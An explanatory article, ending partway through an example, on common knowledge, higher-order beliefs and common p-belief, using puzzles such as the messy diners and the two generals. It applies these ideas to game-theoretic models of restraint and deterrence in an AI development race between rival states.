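# Common knowledge and higher-order beliefs in coordination and deterrence

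## Knowing a fact and knowing that the other side knows it

Common knowledge is a concept from philosophy and game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This matters when people would gain by acting together but nobody can order them to, as is often the case with governments. Two governments may both see that an arms build-up, or a race to build more powerful AI, endangers them. Yet each may continue because it cannot tell whether the other sees the danger, or whether the other knows that it sees the danger too. Deterrence, the attempt to hold a rival back by threats, raises similar questions because a threat works only on someone who believes it.

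Mutual knowledge is weaker than common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if each member knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor, Peter, is going to be late. Every student arrives knowing this, and each may suppose that she is the only one who does. Then a student announces, "Peter told me he will be late again." The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, that they know she knows, and so on without end.

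If everyone knows that Peter will be late, that is first-order mutual knowledge. If everyone knows that everyone knows it, that is second-order mutual knowledge. Each further "everyone knows that" adds one order, and common knowledge is mutual knowledge of every order. Beliefs work the same way. A general's belief that war is close is first-order, and her enemy's belief that she believes it is second-order. Beliefs about beliefs are called higher-order beliefs.

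People often try to establish higher-order knowledge, usually without counting the orders. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's white silk gown. She glares at him, and he says that it was his fault. He already knew that, and he could tell from her glare that she knew it too. He speaks up so that she will know that he knows. Once he has spoken, he knows that she knows that he knows, which is third-order knowledge.

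### The messy diners

Saying aloud what everybody already knows can change what people do, as a familiar puzzle shows. J. E. Littlewood (1953), in *Littlewood's Miscellany*, told it about three ladies in a railway carriage. All have dirty faces and all are laughing, until one of them works out that the others must be laughing at her too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy moves the scene to a barbecue, which makes the steps easier to follow.

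Cathy, Jennifer and Mark have eaten spareribs. Each can see the other two faces but not their own. The cook announces that at least one of them has sauce on their face. He will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone with sauce on their face has wiped it off, and then he will serve dessert. The diners say nothing to each other. They reason without mistakes, and this is common knowledge among them.

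Suppose only Cathy is messy. She sees two clean faces, so the cook's announcement is news to her, and the messy face must be her own. She wipes it at the first ring.

If Cathy and Jennifer are both messy, all three diners know that somebody is messy even before the cook speaks, because each can see at least one messy face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Cathy then reasons that if her own face were clean, Jennifer would have seen two clean faces and wiped her own face at the first ring. Jennifer did not, so Cathy concludes that she herself is messy. Jennifer reasons the same way, and both wipe their faces at the second ring.

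If all three are messy, nobody wipes their face at the first two rings. Cathy knows that if she were clean, Jennifer and Mark would have been in the two-person situation and would have wiped their faces at the second ring. They didn't, so she concludes that she is messy too. Jennifer and Mark reason the same way, and all three wipe at the third ring. In general, with k messy diners, nobody wipes for the first k − 1 rings, and all k wipe at the kth.

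Everybody could already see sauce, but the cook's announcement still added to what they knew about each other's knowledge. Suppose two faces are messy, Cathy's and Jennifer's. Before the cook speaks, Cathy knows that someone is messy because she can see Jennifer. But for all Cathy knows, her own face is clean, in which case Jennifer sees no sauce. So Cathy does not know that Jennifer knows someone is messy. Without the announcement, Cathy could learn nothing from Jennifer's sitting still, however many times the bell rang, because Jennifer would have sat still even if she had seen two clean faces. With three messy faces, the gap is one order higher. Everyone knows that everyone knows someone is messy, but for all Cathy knows, Jennifer thinks Mark might see no sauce.

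| Messy diners | Messy faces each of them sees | Mutual knowledge, before the cook speaks, that someone is messy | When they wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | first ring |
| 2 | one | first order only | second ring |
| 3 | two | first and second order | third ring |

The cook's announcement supplies the missing order of knowledge and every order above it. After that, everyone also learns from the rings at which no one wipes their face. If no one does so at the first ring, it becomes common knowledge that at least two faces are messy. Littlewood's ladies don't need an announcement because each of them can see and hear the others laughing, which has the same effect.

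### A list, a source and a map

Common knowledge can be defined by an infinite list of conditions. Let E(A) mean "everyone knows A". Then A is common knowledge when E(A), E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))), and so on are all true. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) defined it for two people: both know the event, each knows that the other knows it, the first knows that the second knows that the first knows it, and so on.

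The usual objection to common knowledge is that no one can hold infinitely many thoughts. This objection has some force psychologically but less mathematically. If there are finitely many possible states of the world, then after some finite number of orders, further orders of knowledge rule out no more states.

The philosopher David Lewis had found a way round the infinity in 1969, in his book *Convention*. He described the sort of situation that produces the list. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, quotes his definition, which asks for some state of affairs that meets three conditions:

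1. Everyone has reason to believe that the state of affairs holds.
2. It indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that it holds.
3. It indicates to everyone the fact in question.

By "indicates" Lewis meant that reason to believe in the state of affairs would itself give a person reason to believe the other thing.

The student's remark about Peter fits Lewis's description. Everyone heard it and could see that the others heard it, and it gives each student reason to expect a late start. Suppose the students also draw conclusions in much the same way, and have reason to think that they do. Then each can work out that the others, who heard the same remark, also have reason to expect a late start. That is the second order. Applying the same step to this conclusion gives the third, and the step can be repeated without limit. No student needs to go through the whole series, because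 Lewis was describing reasons that people have, whether or not they think them through.

The argument depends heavily on the supposition that people draw conclusions in the same way. Lewis spoke of shared inductive standards and background information, but Vromen points out that Lewis never proved the step that relies on them. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, rebuilt the argument more formally, and their version still needs each person to have reason to believe that the evidence points the others to the same conclusions. Students in one classroom can probably take that for granted, but rival governments often can't. A photograph shown openly to both governments is a poor basis for common knowledge if they interpret such photographs differently, or if either suspects that they do.

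The game theorist Robert Aumann modeled knowledge by listing all the states the world might be in and sorting them into cells for each person. Two states go in the same cell if the person cannot tell them apart. This sorting is called her partition. She knows a fact if it is true in every state in the cell that contains the actual state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* contain a pair of partitions over four states, which are easier to follow using the example of a river. Suppose the river can be at level 1, 2, 3 or 4, and level 4 is a flood. Ann, on one bank, has a gauge that reads "low" at levels 1 and 2 and "high" at levels 3 and 4. Bob, on the other bank, has an alarm that rings only at level 4. Each knows how the other's device works.

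- Ann's cells: {1, 2} and {3, 4}
- Bob's cells: {1, 2, 3} and {4}

The river is at level 1. Ann's gauge reads "low", as it would at level 2, so she knows there is no flood. Bob's alarm is silent, so he knows it too. Ann also knows that Bob knows, because his alarm would be silent at either level. But Bob cannot rule out level 3, where Ann's gauge would read "high" and she would have to allow for a flood. So Bob does not know that Ann knows. The absence of a flood is therefore mutual knowledge but not common knowledge.

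Aumann's test finds this without any talk of who knows what about whom. Start at the true state. Move to any state that shares a cell with it, in either person's partition, and carry on from there. Bob's cell leads from 1 to 3, and Ann's leads from 3 to 4, where there is a flood. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true in every state that such moves can reach. (The set of those states is a cell of what mathematicians call the meet of the two partitions. Here the meet has a single cell, with all four levels in it.)

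Now suppose a reliable loudspeaker announces to both banks that there is no flood. This rules out level 4. Ann still cannot tell 1 from 2, and Bob still cannot tell 1, 2 and 3 apart, so neither has learned anything about the river. But Ann would now know that there is no flood even at level 3, so Bob knows that she knows. No chain of moves ends in a flood any more, and the fact is common knowledge. Theorists call the announcement a public event, which each party observes while seeing that the others observe it.

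The list and the map always give the same result. It is less clear whether Lewis's account is equivalent to them, and Cubitt and Sugden have argued that it differs fundamentally from Aumann's. Aumann's account is probably better for checking whether common knowledge exists in a fully described situation, while Lewis's is more useful for asking how common knowledge could arise.

### Why states mostly have beliefs

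Knowledge has to be true, so a government cannot know that its rival has stopped work on a weapon unless the rival has stopped. The formal theory treats this as an axiom, and dropping it while keeping the others gives a theory of belief. People can hold beliefs about each other's beliefs, just as they can know what others know, but these beliefs can be false at every order. Suppose the cook, as a prank, tells three diners with clean faces that at least one of them has a messy face. If the diners trust him, each sees two clean faces and concludes that her own must be messy. All three then wipe their faces at once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

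Governments are mostly in the position of those diners when they try to work out what other governments think. A government may know the results of its own weapons tests, but it has to use speeches, budgets and intercepted messages to infer how its rival sees the danger. Any of these may be out of date or staged for it to see. The next order of belief is harder to infer. To judge whether the rival realises that it is alarmed, a government has to guess how foreign analysts have read its own speeches and budgets, and those analysts were guessing too.

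In Aumann's partition model, anyone who does not know something knows that she doesn't know it. This is a strong assumption about a person and an even stronger one about a state, whose intelligence service may hold a file that the cabinet has never heard of.

In a 1978 passage that Vromen quotes, Lewis called his term "common knowledge" an unfortunate choice, since there was no assurance that what it named would be knowledge or even true. For states, the practical question is usually how confident each side is at each order of belief. Theorists have a graded notion for this, common p-belief, which replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p".

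### From Hume to Aumann

Before common knowledge had a name, David Hume argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another. The economist Thomas Schelling took up the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), with the example of a married couple who lose each other in a department store without having planned where to meet. Each has to think of a place so obvious that both will be sure it is obvious to both. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* recounts how Lewis built his theory of convention on such games. In doing so, he gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. Friedell had already treated it mathematically in a 1967 technical report, which got little notice. Economists adopted the definition in Aumann's 1976 paper, whose main result concerns whether people who start from the same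 probabilities can knowingly disagree. They did so without drawing on Lewis, and Cubitt and Sugden think that they overlooked some of his best ideas as a result.

Schelling's couple also illustrate equilibrium, the central notion of game theory. An equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. If the store has four floors, there are four obvious equilibria, one for each floor, because each spouse does best by going to the floor the other chooses.

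The couple must still choose a floor. Robert should try the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will, and she will go only if she is confident enough that he will. Each therefore needs some confidence about the other's confidence, and so on. Common knowledge that both are heading for the second floor would end this regress. They may well have this common knowledge if the coffee bar is on that floor and each knows how the other feels about cappuccino.

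## Why restraint can depend on what a rival believes

Robert and Liz want the same thing, so each only has to guess where the other will go. Two governments developing the same dangerous technology have a harder problem. Both may be better off if both hold back, but each may also gain by pressing on while the other holds back. How much their beliefs about each other matter depends on how large that gain is compared with the danger.

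Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) made this comparison using a small model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically or militarily important tasks. In the model, two countries each choose a pace of development once, without seeing the other's choice. Each can show restraint by keeping to the baseline pace or race by accelerating, which takes resources away from reducing risk.

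Exactly one of the two countries develops AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that restrains while its rival races has a lower chance, x. If either country races, both countries' payoffs fall by c, no matter who raced or who won. This reduction represents the danger from misuse of AI, war between great powers and loss of control, which means AI systems acting outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

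### The restraint game

Let A = 9, B = 1 and x = 1/4. If both countries restrain, each has an even chance of 9 or 1, which is worth 5 on average. A country that races alone gets 9 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which is worth 7, less the danger cost. Its restrained rival gets 3, less the same cost. These are the payoffs to one country:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
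| Restrain | 5 | 3 − c |
| Race | 7 − c | 5 − c |

Leaving the danger aside, racing is worth 2 more than restraint whatever the rival does. It raises the payoff from 5 to 7 if the rival restrains, and from 3 to 5 if the rival races. In general, this gain is g = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which here is 1/4 × 8 = 2.

If g is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c = 1, for example, a country gets 6 rather than 5 by racing against a restrained rival, and 4 rather than 2 by racing against a rival that also races. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do. Both end up with 4, when mutual restraint would have given them 5 each.

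If c is larger than g, it is a coordination game. Suppose c = 4. Racing against a restrained rival now has a payoff of only 3, so a country that expects restraint does best to restrain too. But if the rival races, the payoff is −1 for restraint and 1 for racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and the countries much prefer mutual restraint.

### How confident a country has to be

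In the coordination game, a country has to judge how likely its rival is to restrain. Call that probability q. Racing brings the gain g in any case. It also brings on the danger cost c, but only if the rival restrains, because a racing rival would have brought it on already. The expected cost of racing is therefore q × c, and restraint pays when q × c is at least g. In other words, restraint pays when

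q ≥ g/c.

The payoff table gives the same answer. If the rival shows restraint with probability q, restraint is worth 5q + (3 − c)(1 − q) and racing is worth (7 − c)q + (5 − c)(1 − q). Restraint is therefore worth cq − 2 more than racing, and the two are equal when q = 2/c. This threshold is the critical confidence, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which one's own restraint pays. Abraham and colleagues do not calculate it, but it follows from their payoffs.

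| Danger cost c | Game | Critical confidence g/c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | prisoner's dilemma | 2, which no probability can reach |
| 3 | coordination game | 2/3 |
| 4 | coordination game | 1/2 |
| 10 | coordination game | 1/5 |

The numbers depend on the assumption that two racers create no more danger than one. Abraham and colleagues mention that this may be wrong. If the danger lowers each country's payoff by 4 when one races and by 5 when both race, restraint reduces the danger even when the rival races, and the critical confidence falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

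### How beliefs about danger get into q

A country's q is a belief about what its rival will do, which depends on what the rival believes. Suppose two countries, North and South, each privately put the danger at 4. North will restrain only if it is at least 50% confident that South will too. But North thinks there is a 60% chance that South puts the danger at only 1, in which case South will race whatever it expects North to do. North's q therefore cannot be higher than 40%, so North races. If South reasons the same way, both get 1 instead of 5, even though both see the danger and would have restrained if they had been sure of each other.

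Suppose North now learns that South does put the danger at 4. Both countries may still race. South needs 50% confidence in North to hold back, and it may think there is a 60% chance that North puts the danger at 1. If so, South will race, and if North realises this, it will race too. This can happen even though both countries see the danger and North knows that South sees it, because South doesn't know that North sees it. The same kind of doubt can arise at every higher order of belief.

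These doubts would do less harm if the danger were greater. If both countries put the danger at 10, a 40% chance that the rival sees it would be more than enough to make restraint worthwhile, provided that a rival who sees it will also show restraint.

Abraham and colleagues leave such doubts out of their model, in which both countries have the same information and perceive the same danger, and they leave differing perceptions for future work. Yet they conclude that the United States and China can act on aligned incentives only if they have robust ways to share information, establish common knowledge and verify each other's commitments. The calculation with North and South gives a reason for this conclusion that their model doesn't. It also suggests that "only if" is too strong, since a country can sometimes show restraint with modest confidence in its rival.

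Common knowledge of the danger isn't enough either. Suppose it is common knowledge that c = 4. Each country then knows that the other sees the danger, but each may still expect the other to race out of mistrust, and joint racing is still an equilibrium. Verification helps because it provides evidence of what the rival is doing rather than what it fears.

It matters even more when the countries choose repeatedly. In a second version of the RAND model, they choose a pace in every round until one of them develops AGI. Suppose each restrains until the other races, and then races for good. A country that cheats gets a one-round head start, but AGI may well not arrive in that round. If neither pace brings other returns before AGI arrives, the RAND formula makes joint restraint stable whenever c is larger than g multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. With c = 1, where the one-shot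 game is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint can last if that chance is below one half. Profits from faster development would make cheating more tempting. This strategy also works only if each country can tell when the other has started to race.

### The trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) derive the coordination game from the assumptions of people who want to race to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. Those people expect it to give the first state that has it a decisive military advantage, and they conclude that the United States must get it first.

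Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence could defeat any army. They reply that rivals would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the state that built the superintelligence lost control of it, that state's own armed forces would be too weak to stop it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the superintelligence could use it to take over the country. Given these dangers, each state should prefer joint restraint to racing, and should race only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game.

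In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and joint racing is worth 1. A lone racer gets 2 and a lone restrainer gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two values, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did.) By the same arithmetic as before, the critical confidence is only 1/9. They argue that the required confidence falls as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens, so verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) makes the same point for general readers.

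In the restraint game, the gap between joint restraint and joint racing is c, and g/c falls as c rises if g stays fixed. But a decisive military advantage would make losing the race much worse, which would widen the difference between A and B and so raise g as well. If g and c both double, the critical confidence does not change.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would too. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. It regards these outcomes as equally bad, so it goes ahead, preferring a 10% risk to a 20% one.

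Katzke and Futerman also suggest that trust could rest largely on each state seeing that the other is rational, since a rational state would have no reason to break the agreement. This doesn't follow, because in a coordination game a rational state races if it expects its rival to race. Two states can each know that the other is rational and still both race. They need some reason to expect restraint, such as a record of having kept the agreement. Katzke and Futerman also say that a verification regime could provide the initial trust, which would then grow as the states observed the treaty, and this seems a sounder basis.

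### Does a shared danger drop out?

Many people think that none of this would help, because racing is best whatever the rival does. The popular version of the argument is that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. A LessWrong forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, summarizes this version before arguing against it. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the argument to Washington and Beijing. In its account, both understand that the technology is unsafe, but they share the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. On this view, they could have perfect common knowledge of the danger and still race.

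Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the argument a mathematical form. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it turns out safe, D the cost of ruin to each country and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the two countries' payoffs are:

- for the country that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other country, −(1 − π)D

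The loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever πV is larger than I, however bad D is.

Take V = 6, π = 1/2, D = 10 and I = 1. The first country to deploy expects −3 and the other −5, so each would rather be first, even though deploying has a negative expected payoff. Tan calls the range of V for which this happens the "suicide region". With these values of π, D and I, it runs from V = 2 to V = 12. Raising D to 100 extends it to V = 102. Tan concludes that a greater danger does not deter anyone, and only enlarges the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss.

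But a third possibility is that neither country deploys. Both then get 0, which is better than −3, so a country that expected its rival to wait would wait too. This is true throughout the suicide region, because deploying first there brings an expected loss. So if the rival might wait, the suicide region is a coordination game. Raising D then enlarges the set of cases in which mutual restraint could be stable, which is nearly the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

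Tan explicitly rules out this possibility by assumption. Unlike in RAND's model, he says, the race in his is already under way and the rival accelerates by default. In the restraint game, this amounts to setting q at zero. The danger cancels out there too, since 5 − c is 2 more than 3 − c whatever c is. Tan's result therefore shows that danger can't deter a country that is already sure its rival will race, but not that racing is best against a rival who would restrain.

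Governments may in fact be that sure. A government that can see its rival building new data centres has some grounds for a low q, and a joint statement about danger may not raise it by much. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could help. If it showed that the rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader could take the danger into account again. Near the end of the race, however, a lagging country might learn from monitoring that it was about to lose and respond by deploying an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine verification with an agreement to share the prize. Leaving V aside and using the numbers above (π = 1/2, D = 10 and I = 1), the second country would have to receive about 45% of the value of AGI for competing countries to delay deployment as long as a planner who counted both countries' losses would. In the restraint game, sharing the prize raises B, which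 reduces g.

Beliefs about a rival's competence can weaken restraint. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI would have a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. If it expects the rival to deploy whenever it holds back, the danger no longer cancels out and adds (0.6 − 0.4) × D to the incentive to go first, which is 2 when D = 10 and 20 when D = 100. Two countries that each trusted themselves more than the other could therefore race harder as they became more alarmed.

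Some experimental evidence suggests that people race partly in response to each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that some unsafe development persisted even when the risk was high. Players' choices were influenced by their position in the race and their rivals' moves, but were not predicted by their measured attitudes to risk. The game was stylised, and governments may behave differently, but the result counts against explaining racing simply as a failure to take danger seriously.

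### Is the danger bigger than the prize?

The two sides disagree about whether c is larger than g. Those who call racing dominant think g is larger, which means a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would show restraint. Common knowledge of the danger would not change that, although new evidence that raised both governments' estimates of c might. Katzke and Futerman think c is larger, in which case beliefs about the rival can decide the outcome.

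Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not had peer review, make it possible to put rough numbers on the dividing line. They count a safe win as 1 and let loss of control cost C. A winner who raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner who paused has none. For two evenly matched countries, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider, their formulas give these ranges:

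| | Racing is always best | Best choice depends on the rival | Pausing is always best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser gets 0.3 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

If losing control would mean extinction, the harm seems likely to exceed 1.6 times the value of victory. But the result depends heavily on the 15% figure, an estimate drawn from surveys of experts. It also requires the countries to be about equal. When one is ahead, in some cases the leader pauses and the laggard still races.

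The last column of the table has no counterpart in the restraint game, where a country can do nothing about the danger once its rival races. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a country that pauses may still win, and then the outcome is safe. If C is high enough, that chance is worth more than the advantage of racing, so neither country needs to know what the other believes. Beliefs about the rival matter when C is in the middle range. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective fact and leave the countries' beliefs about each other's estimates of C to future work.

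Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model where two firms can change their speed at any moment. When AI capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. The size of the danger matters here because a firm can reduce the danger by pausing, and its rival can see the pause and respond. When firms can hide their newest systems for a while, pacing is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

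Restraint also depends heavily on how valuable it is to win. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. For states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt in *Against racing to AGI* that the winner could completely dominate the loser. If they are right, A and B are closer together than advocates of racing suppose, and g is smaller. For example, raising B from 1 to 5 lowers g from 2 to 1, so with a danger cost of 4, restraint requires only 25% confidence in the rival.

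## How close to common knowledge is close enough

A government that sees a danger and wants its rival to know that it does can send a message. If the message might not arrive, the government can ask for a reply, and the rival can ask for confirmation of the reply. The same problem arises in computer networks, and computer scientists found in the 1970s that no number of confirmations can make both sides certain.

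### Two generals and a messenger

A standard example is the coordinated-attack problem, which Jim Gray posed in 1978. Two divisions of an army occupy two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured.

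General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. General B now knows of the proposal, but A doesn't know that he does, so B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. A now knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that A knows this, so he cannot count on A to attack. A would have to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on, with each delivery adding only one order of knowledge.

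Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no plan can work. Suppose some plan makes the generals attack after four messages have arrived, and no plan works with fewer. Whoever sends the fourth message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. If the plan guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone, the other general must attack even if the fourth message never reaches him. Three messages would then be enough, which contradicts the supposition. The same argument works for any number of messages, and with none the generals have no plan to attack.

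If a plan never leaves a general to attack alone, a general who attacks knows that the other is attacking too. He also knows that the other knows this, since both rely on the same plan, and so on without end. The attack must therefore be common knowledge. But Halpern and Moses prove that if any message may fail to arrive, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. Under such a plan, therefore, neither general ever attacks.

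Even guaranteed delivery may not create common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or exactly one hour later, and A sends one at noon. He cannot be sure that B has it until one o'clock. B cannot tell whether the message was delayed, so he must wait an hour after receiving it to be sure that A knows it arrived. For all A knows, B received it at one o'clock, so A must wait until two to be sure that B knows that A knows it arrived. Each further round of "A knows that B knows" takes another hour, so the message never becomes common knowledge. If both generals have the same clock, A can solve the problem by writing "sent at noon" on the message. At one o'clock it then becomes common knowledge that he sent it.

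But no two real clocks agree perfectly, and no two people take in an announcement at the same instant, so by Halpern and Moses's strict standard even the cook at the barbecue could not give the diners common knowledge. They conclude that only perfectly simultaneous action needs common knowledge in this sense. If people only need to act within a few seconds of each other, it is enough that everyone learns the fact within that interval, everyone learns within it that everyone does so, and so on. With an unreliable messenger, no plan can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will, but a plan can make it very likely that both attack.

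### The electronic mail game

Governments rarely insist on certainty either. In the restraint game, a country facing a danger cost of 3 needs to be only 2/3 confident that its rival will hold back. Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that automatic replies can make coordination impossible even for players willing to take such a risk, and even when each message has a 90% chance of arriving.

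His example can be adapted to North and South. The technology is equally likely to be safe (c = 1) or dangerous (c = 3). North finds out which it is, but South does not. If the technology is safe, North's computer sends nothing. If it is dangerous, North's computer sends South a warning, South's computer replies, and the two keep confirming each other's messages until one fails to arrive. Each message has a 10% chance of failing. Each country then decides whether to restrain or race.

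1. If the technology is safe, North races, because at c = 1 racing is best whatever South does.
2. Suppose South has received nothing. Either the technology is safe, which had a probability of 0.5, or it is dangerous and the warning failed, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. South therefore puts a probability of 91% on the technology being safe and on North racing, so South races.
3. Suppose North has sent a warning and had no reply. Either the warning failed, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and the reply failed, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that the warning failed is 0.1/0.19, or 1/(2 − 0.1), which is about 53%. If it failed, South has received nothing and races. North can therefore be at most 47% confident that South will restrain, and it needs 67%, so North races.
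4. Suppose South has received the warning and replied, but has heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, there is a 53% chance that its reply failed. If so, North has had no reply and races, so South races too.

The same argument applies after any number of messages. A country that sent a message and got no reply thinks it more likely than not that its message failed, in which case its rival will race. When the technology is dangerous, nine messages arrive on average before one fails. Although both countries then know of the danger, and each knows that the other knows, to several orders, they still race, as they would have with no messages.

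A more reliable channel doesn't help. Even if only one message in a million failed, a country waiting for an answer would still think it slightly more likely that its own message had failed than that the answer had, so its confidence in its rival could never reach one half. *Faulty Communication*, a later study of variations on the game, found that the result also holds with more realistic timing and in some arrangements with more than two players.

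Rubinstein himself said the result is counterintuitive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we would surely expect people to cooperate after 17 messages. Leaders may not reason through that many steps, but restraint can survive even between countries whose leaders do.

### When restraint survives

If the danger is great enough, the induction fails at step 3. With c = 10, the critical confidence is only 1/5, so a North that is 47% confident has enough confidence to restrain. North can then hold back whenever it knows of the danger, and South can hold back whenever the warning reaches it. Neither would gain by doing otherwise. When one message in ten fails, this works for any c above about 4.2. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so the messages make restraint possible but don't guarantee it.

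Restraint can also survive at c = 3 if the countries don't send replies. Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989) showed that a single message can be enough for coordination. Suppose North sends one warning and both countries know that no reply will follow. North is 90% sure that the warning arrived, well above the 2/3 threshold. If South restrains on receiving the warning, North gets 4.5 on average from restraint and 3.8 from racing. Once South has the warning, it knows that North sees the danger, so it can restrain too.

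Under this arrangement, North never finds out whether South knows, so it knows less than it would after a reply. It still does better, because silence doesn't lower its confidence. When North expects a reply and none comes, its confidence that South knows falls from 90% to 47%. When a reply does come, North is reassured, but South doesn't know whether the reply arrived.

As an intermediate option, the countries could agree on a fixed number of messages. The country that sends the last one expects no answer, so it remains 90% confident that the message arrived. A country still waiting for an answer is at most 47% confident that its message arrived, and at c = 3 it races. Both countries therefore show restraint only if every message arrives.

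| Number of messages agreed | Highest chance that both restrain when c = 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 35% |
| no limit | 0 |

It also matters when the countries choose their policies. In the earlier case of unlimited replies, they could choose before the exchange begins, with North planning to restrain whenever there is danger and South whenever it receives the warning. The only flaw in this plan is that North would do better to race if it got no reply. Racing would gain it about 0.6 in those cases, which make up 19% of dangerous situations, or only about 0.1 on average. The plan itself is worth 4.5 to North when there is danger, compared with 2 for mutual racing. Monderer and Samet proved more generally that a plan can be very nearly an equilibrium when the players judge it in advance, but not once they see which messages have arrived. Binding standing orders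 could therefore help if each country believed that the other would follow them.

### Common p-belief

Counting orders of knowledge is a poor guide to how close a group is to common knowledge. North and South can't restrain at c = 3 after nine messages, which give them several orders, but they can after a single warning with no reply, which gives them only one. Monderer and Samet proposed a better measure, common p-belief. As Kajii and Morris (1997) explain in *Common p-Belief*, it requires each person to put the chance of the event at p or higher, to be at least p confident that everyone else does the same, and so on without end.

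Common p-belief, like common knowledge, involves beliefs at every order, but it requires only a probability of at least p at each order, not certainty. If the single warning arrives, the danger is common 0.9-belief. Both countries then know of the danger. South is certain that the warning arrived, North is 90% sure, and each knows how confident the other is if it did arrive, so neither's confidence falls below 90% at any higher order. With unlimited replies, the danger is common p-belief only for values of p up to 0.47, however many messages arrive. For any higher p, belief at some order falls below p, because a country that has received no answer thinks it more likely that its last message failed than that the reply did.

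This measure can be compared directly with the critical confidence. If both countries know their own danger costs, restraint can be an equilibrium when the danger is common p-belief with p at least g/c:

| | p needed (g/c) | One warning, no reply (p = 0.9) | Unlimited replies (p = 0.47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 3 | 0.67 | restraint possible | both race |
| c = 10 | 0.20 | restraint possible | restraint possible |

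How close to common knowledge two rivals must come therefore depends on what they stand to lose.

### A sailboat in plain view

Some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge, even of something they are looking at together. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, imagines a game show with two contestants, Roman and Columba, who reason perfectly and can see each other's faces. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another boat chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both contestants press their buttons, each wins $1,000. If only one presses, or if the mast isn't taller, whoever pressed pays $100. The new mast is 300 cm tall, so it seems completely obvious to both that it is taller.

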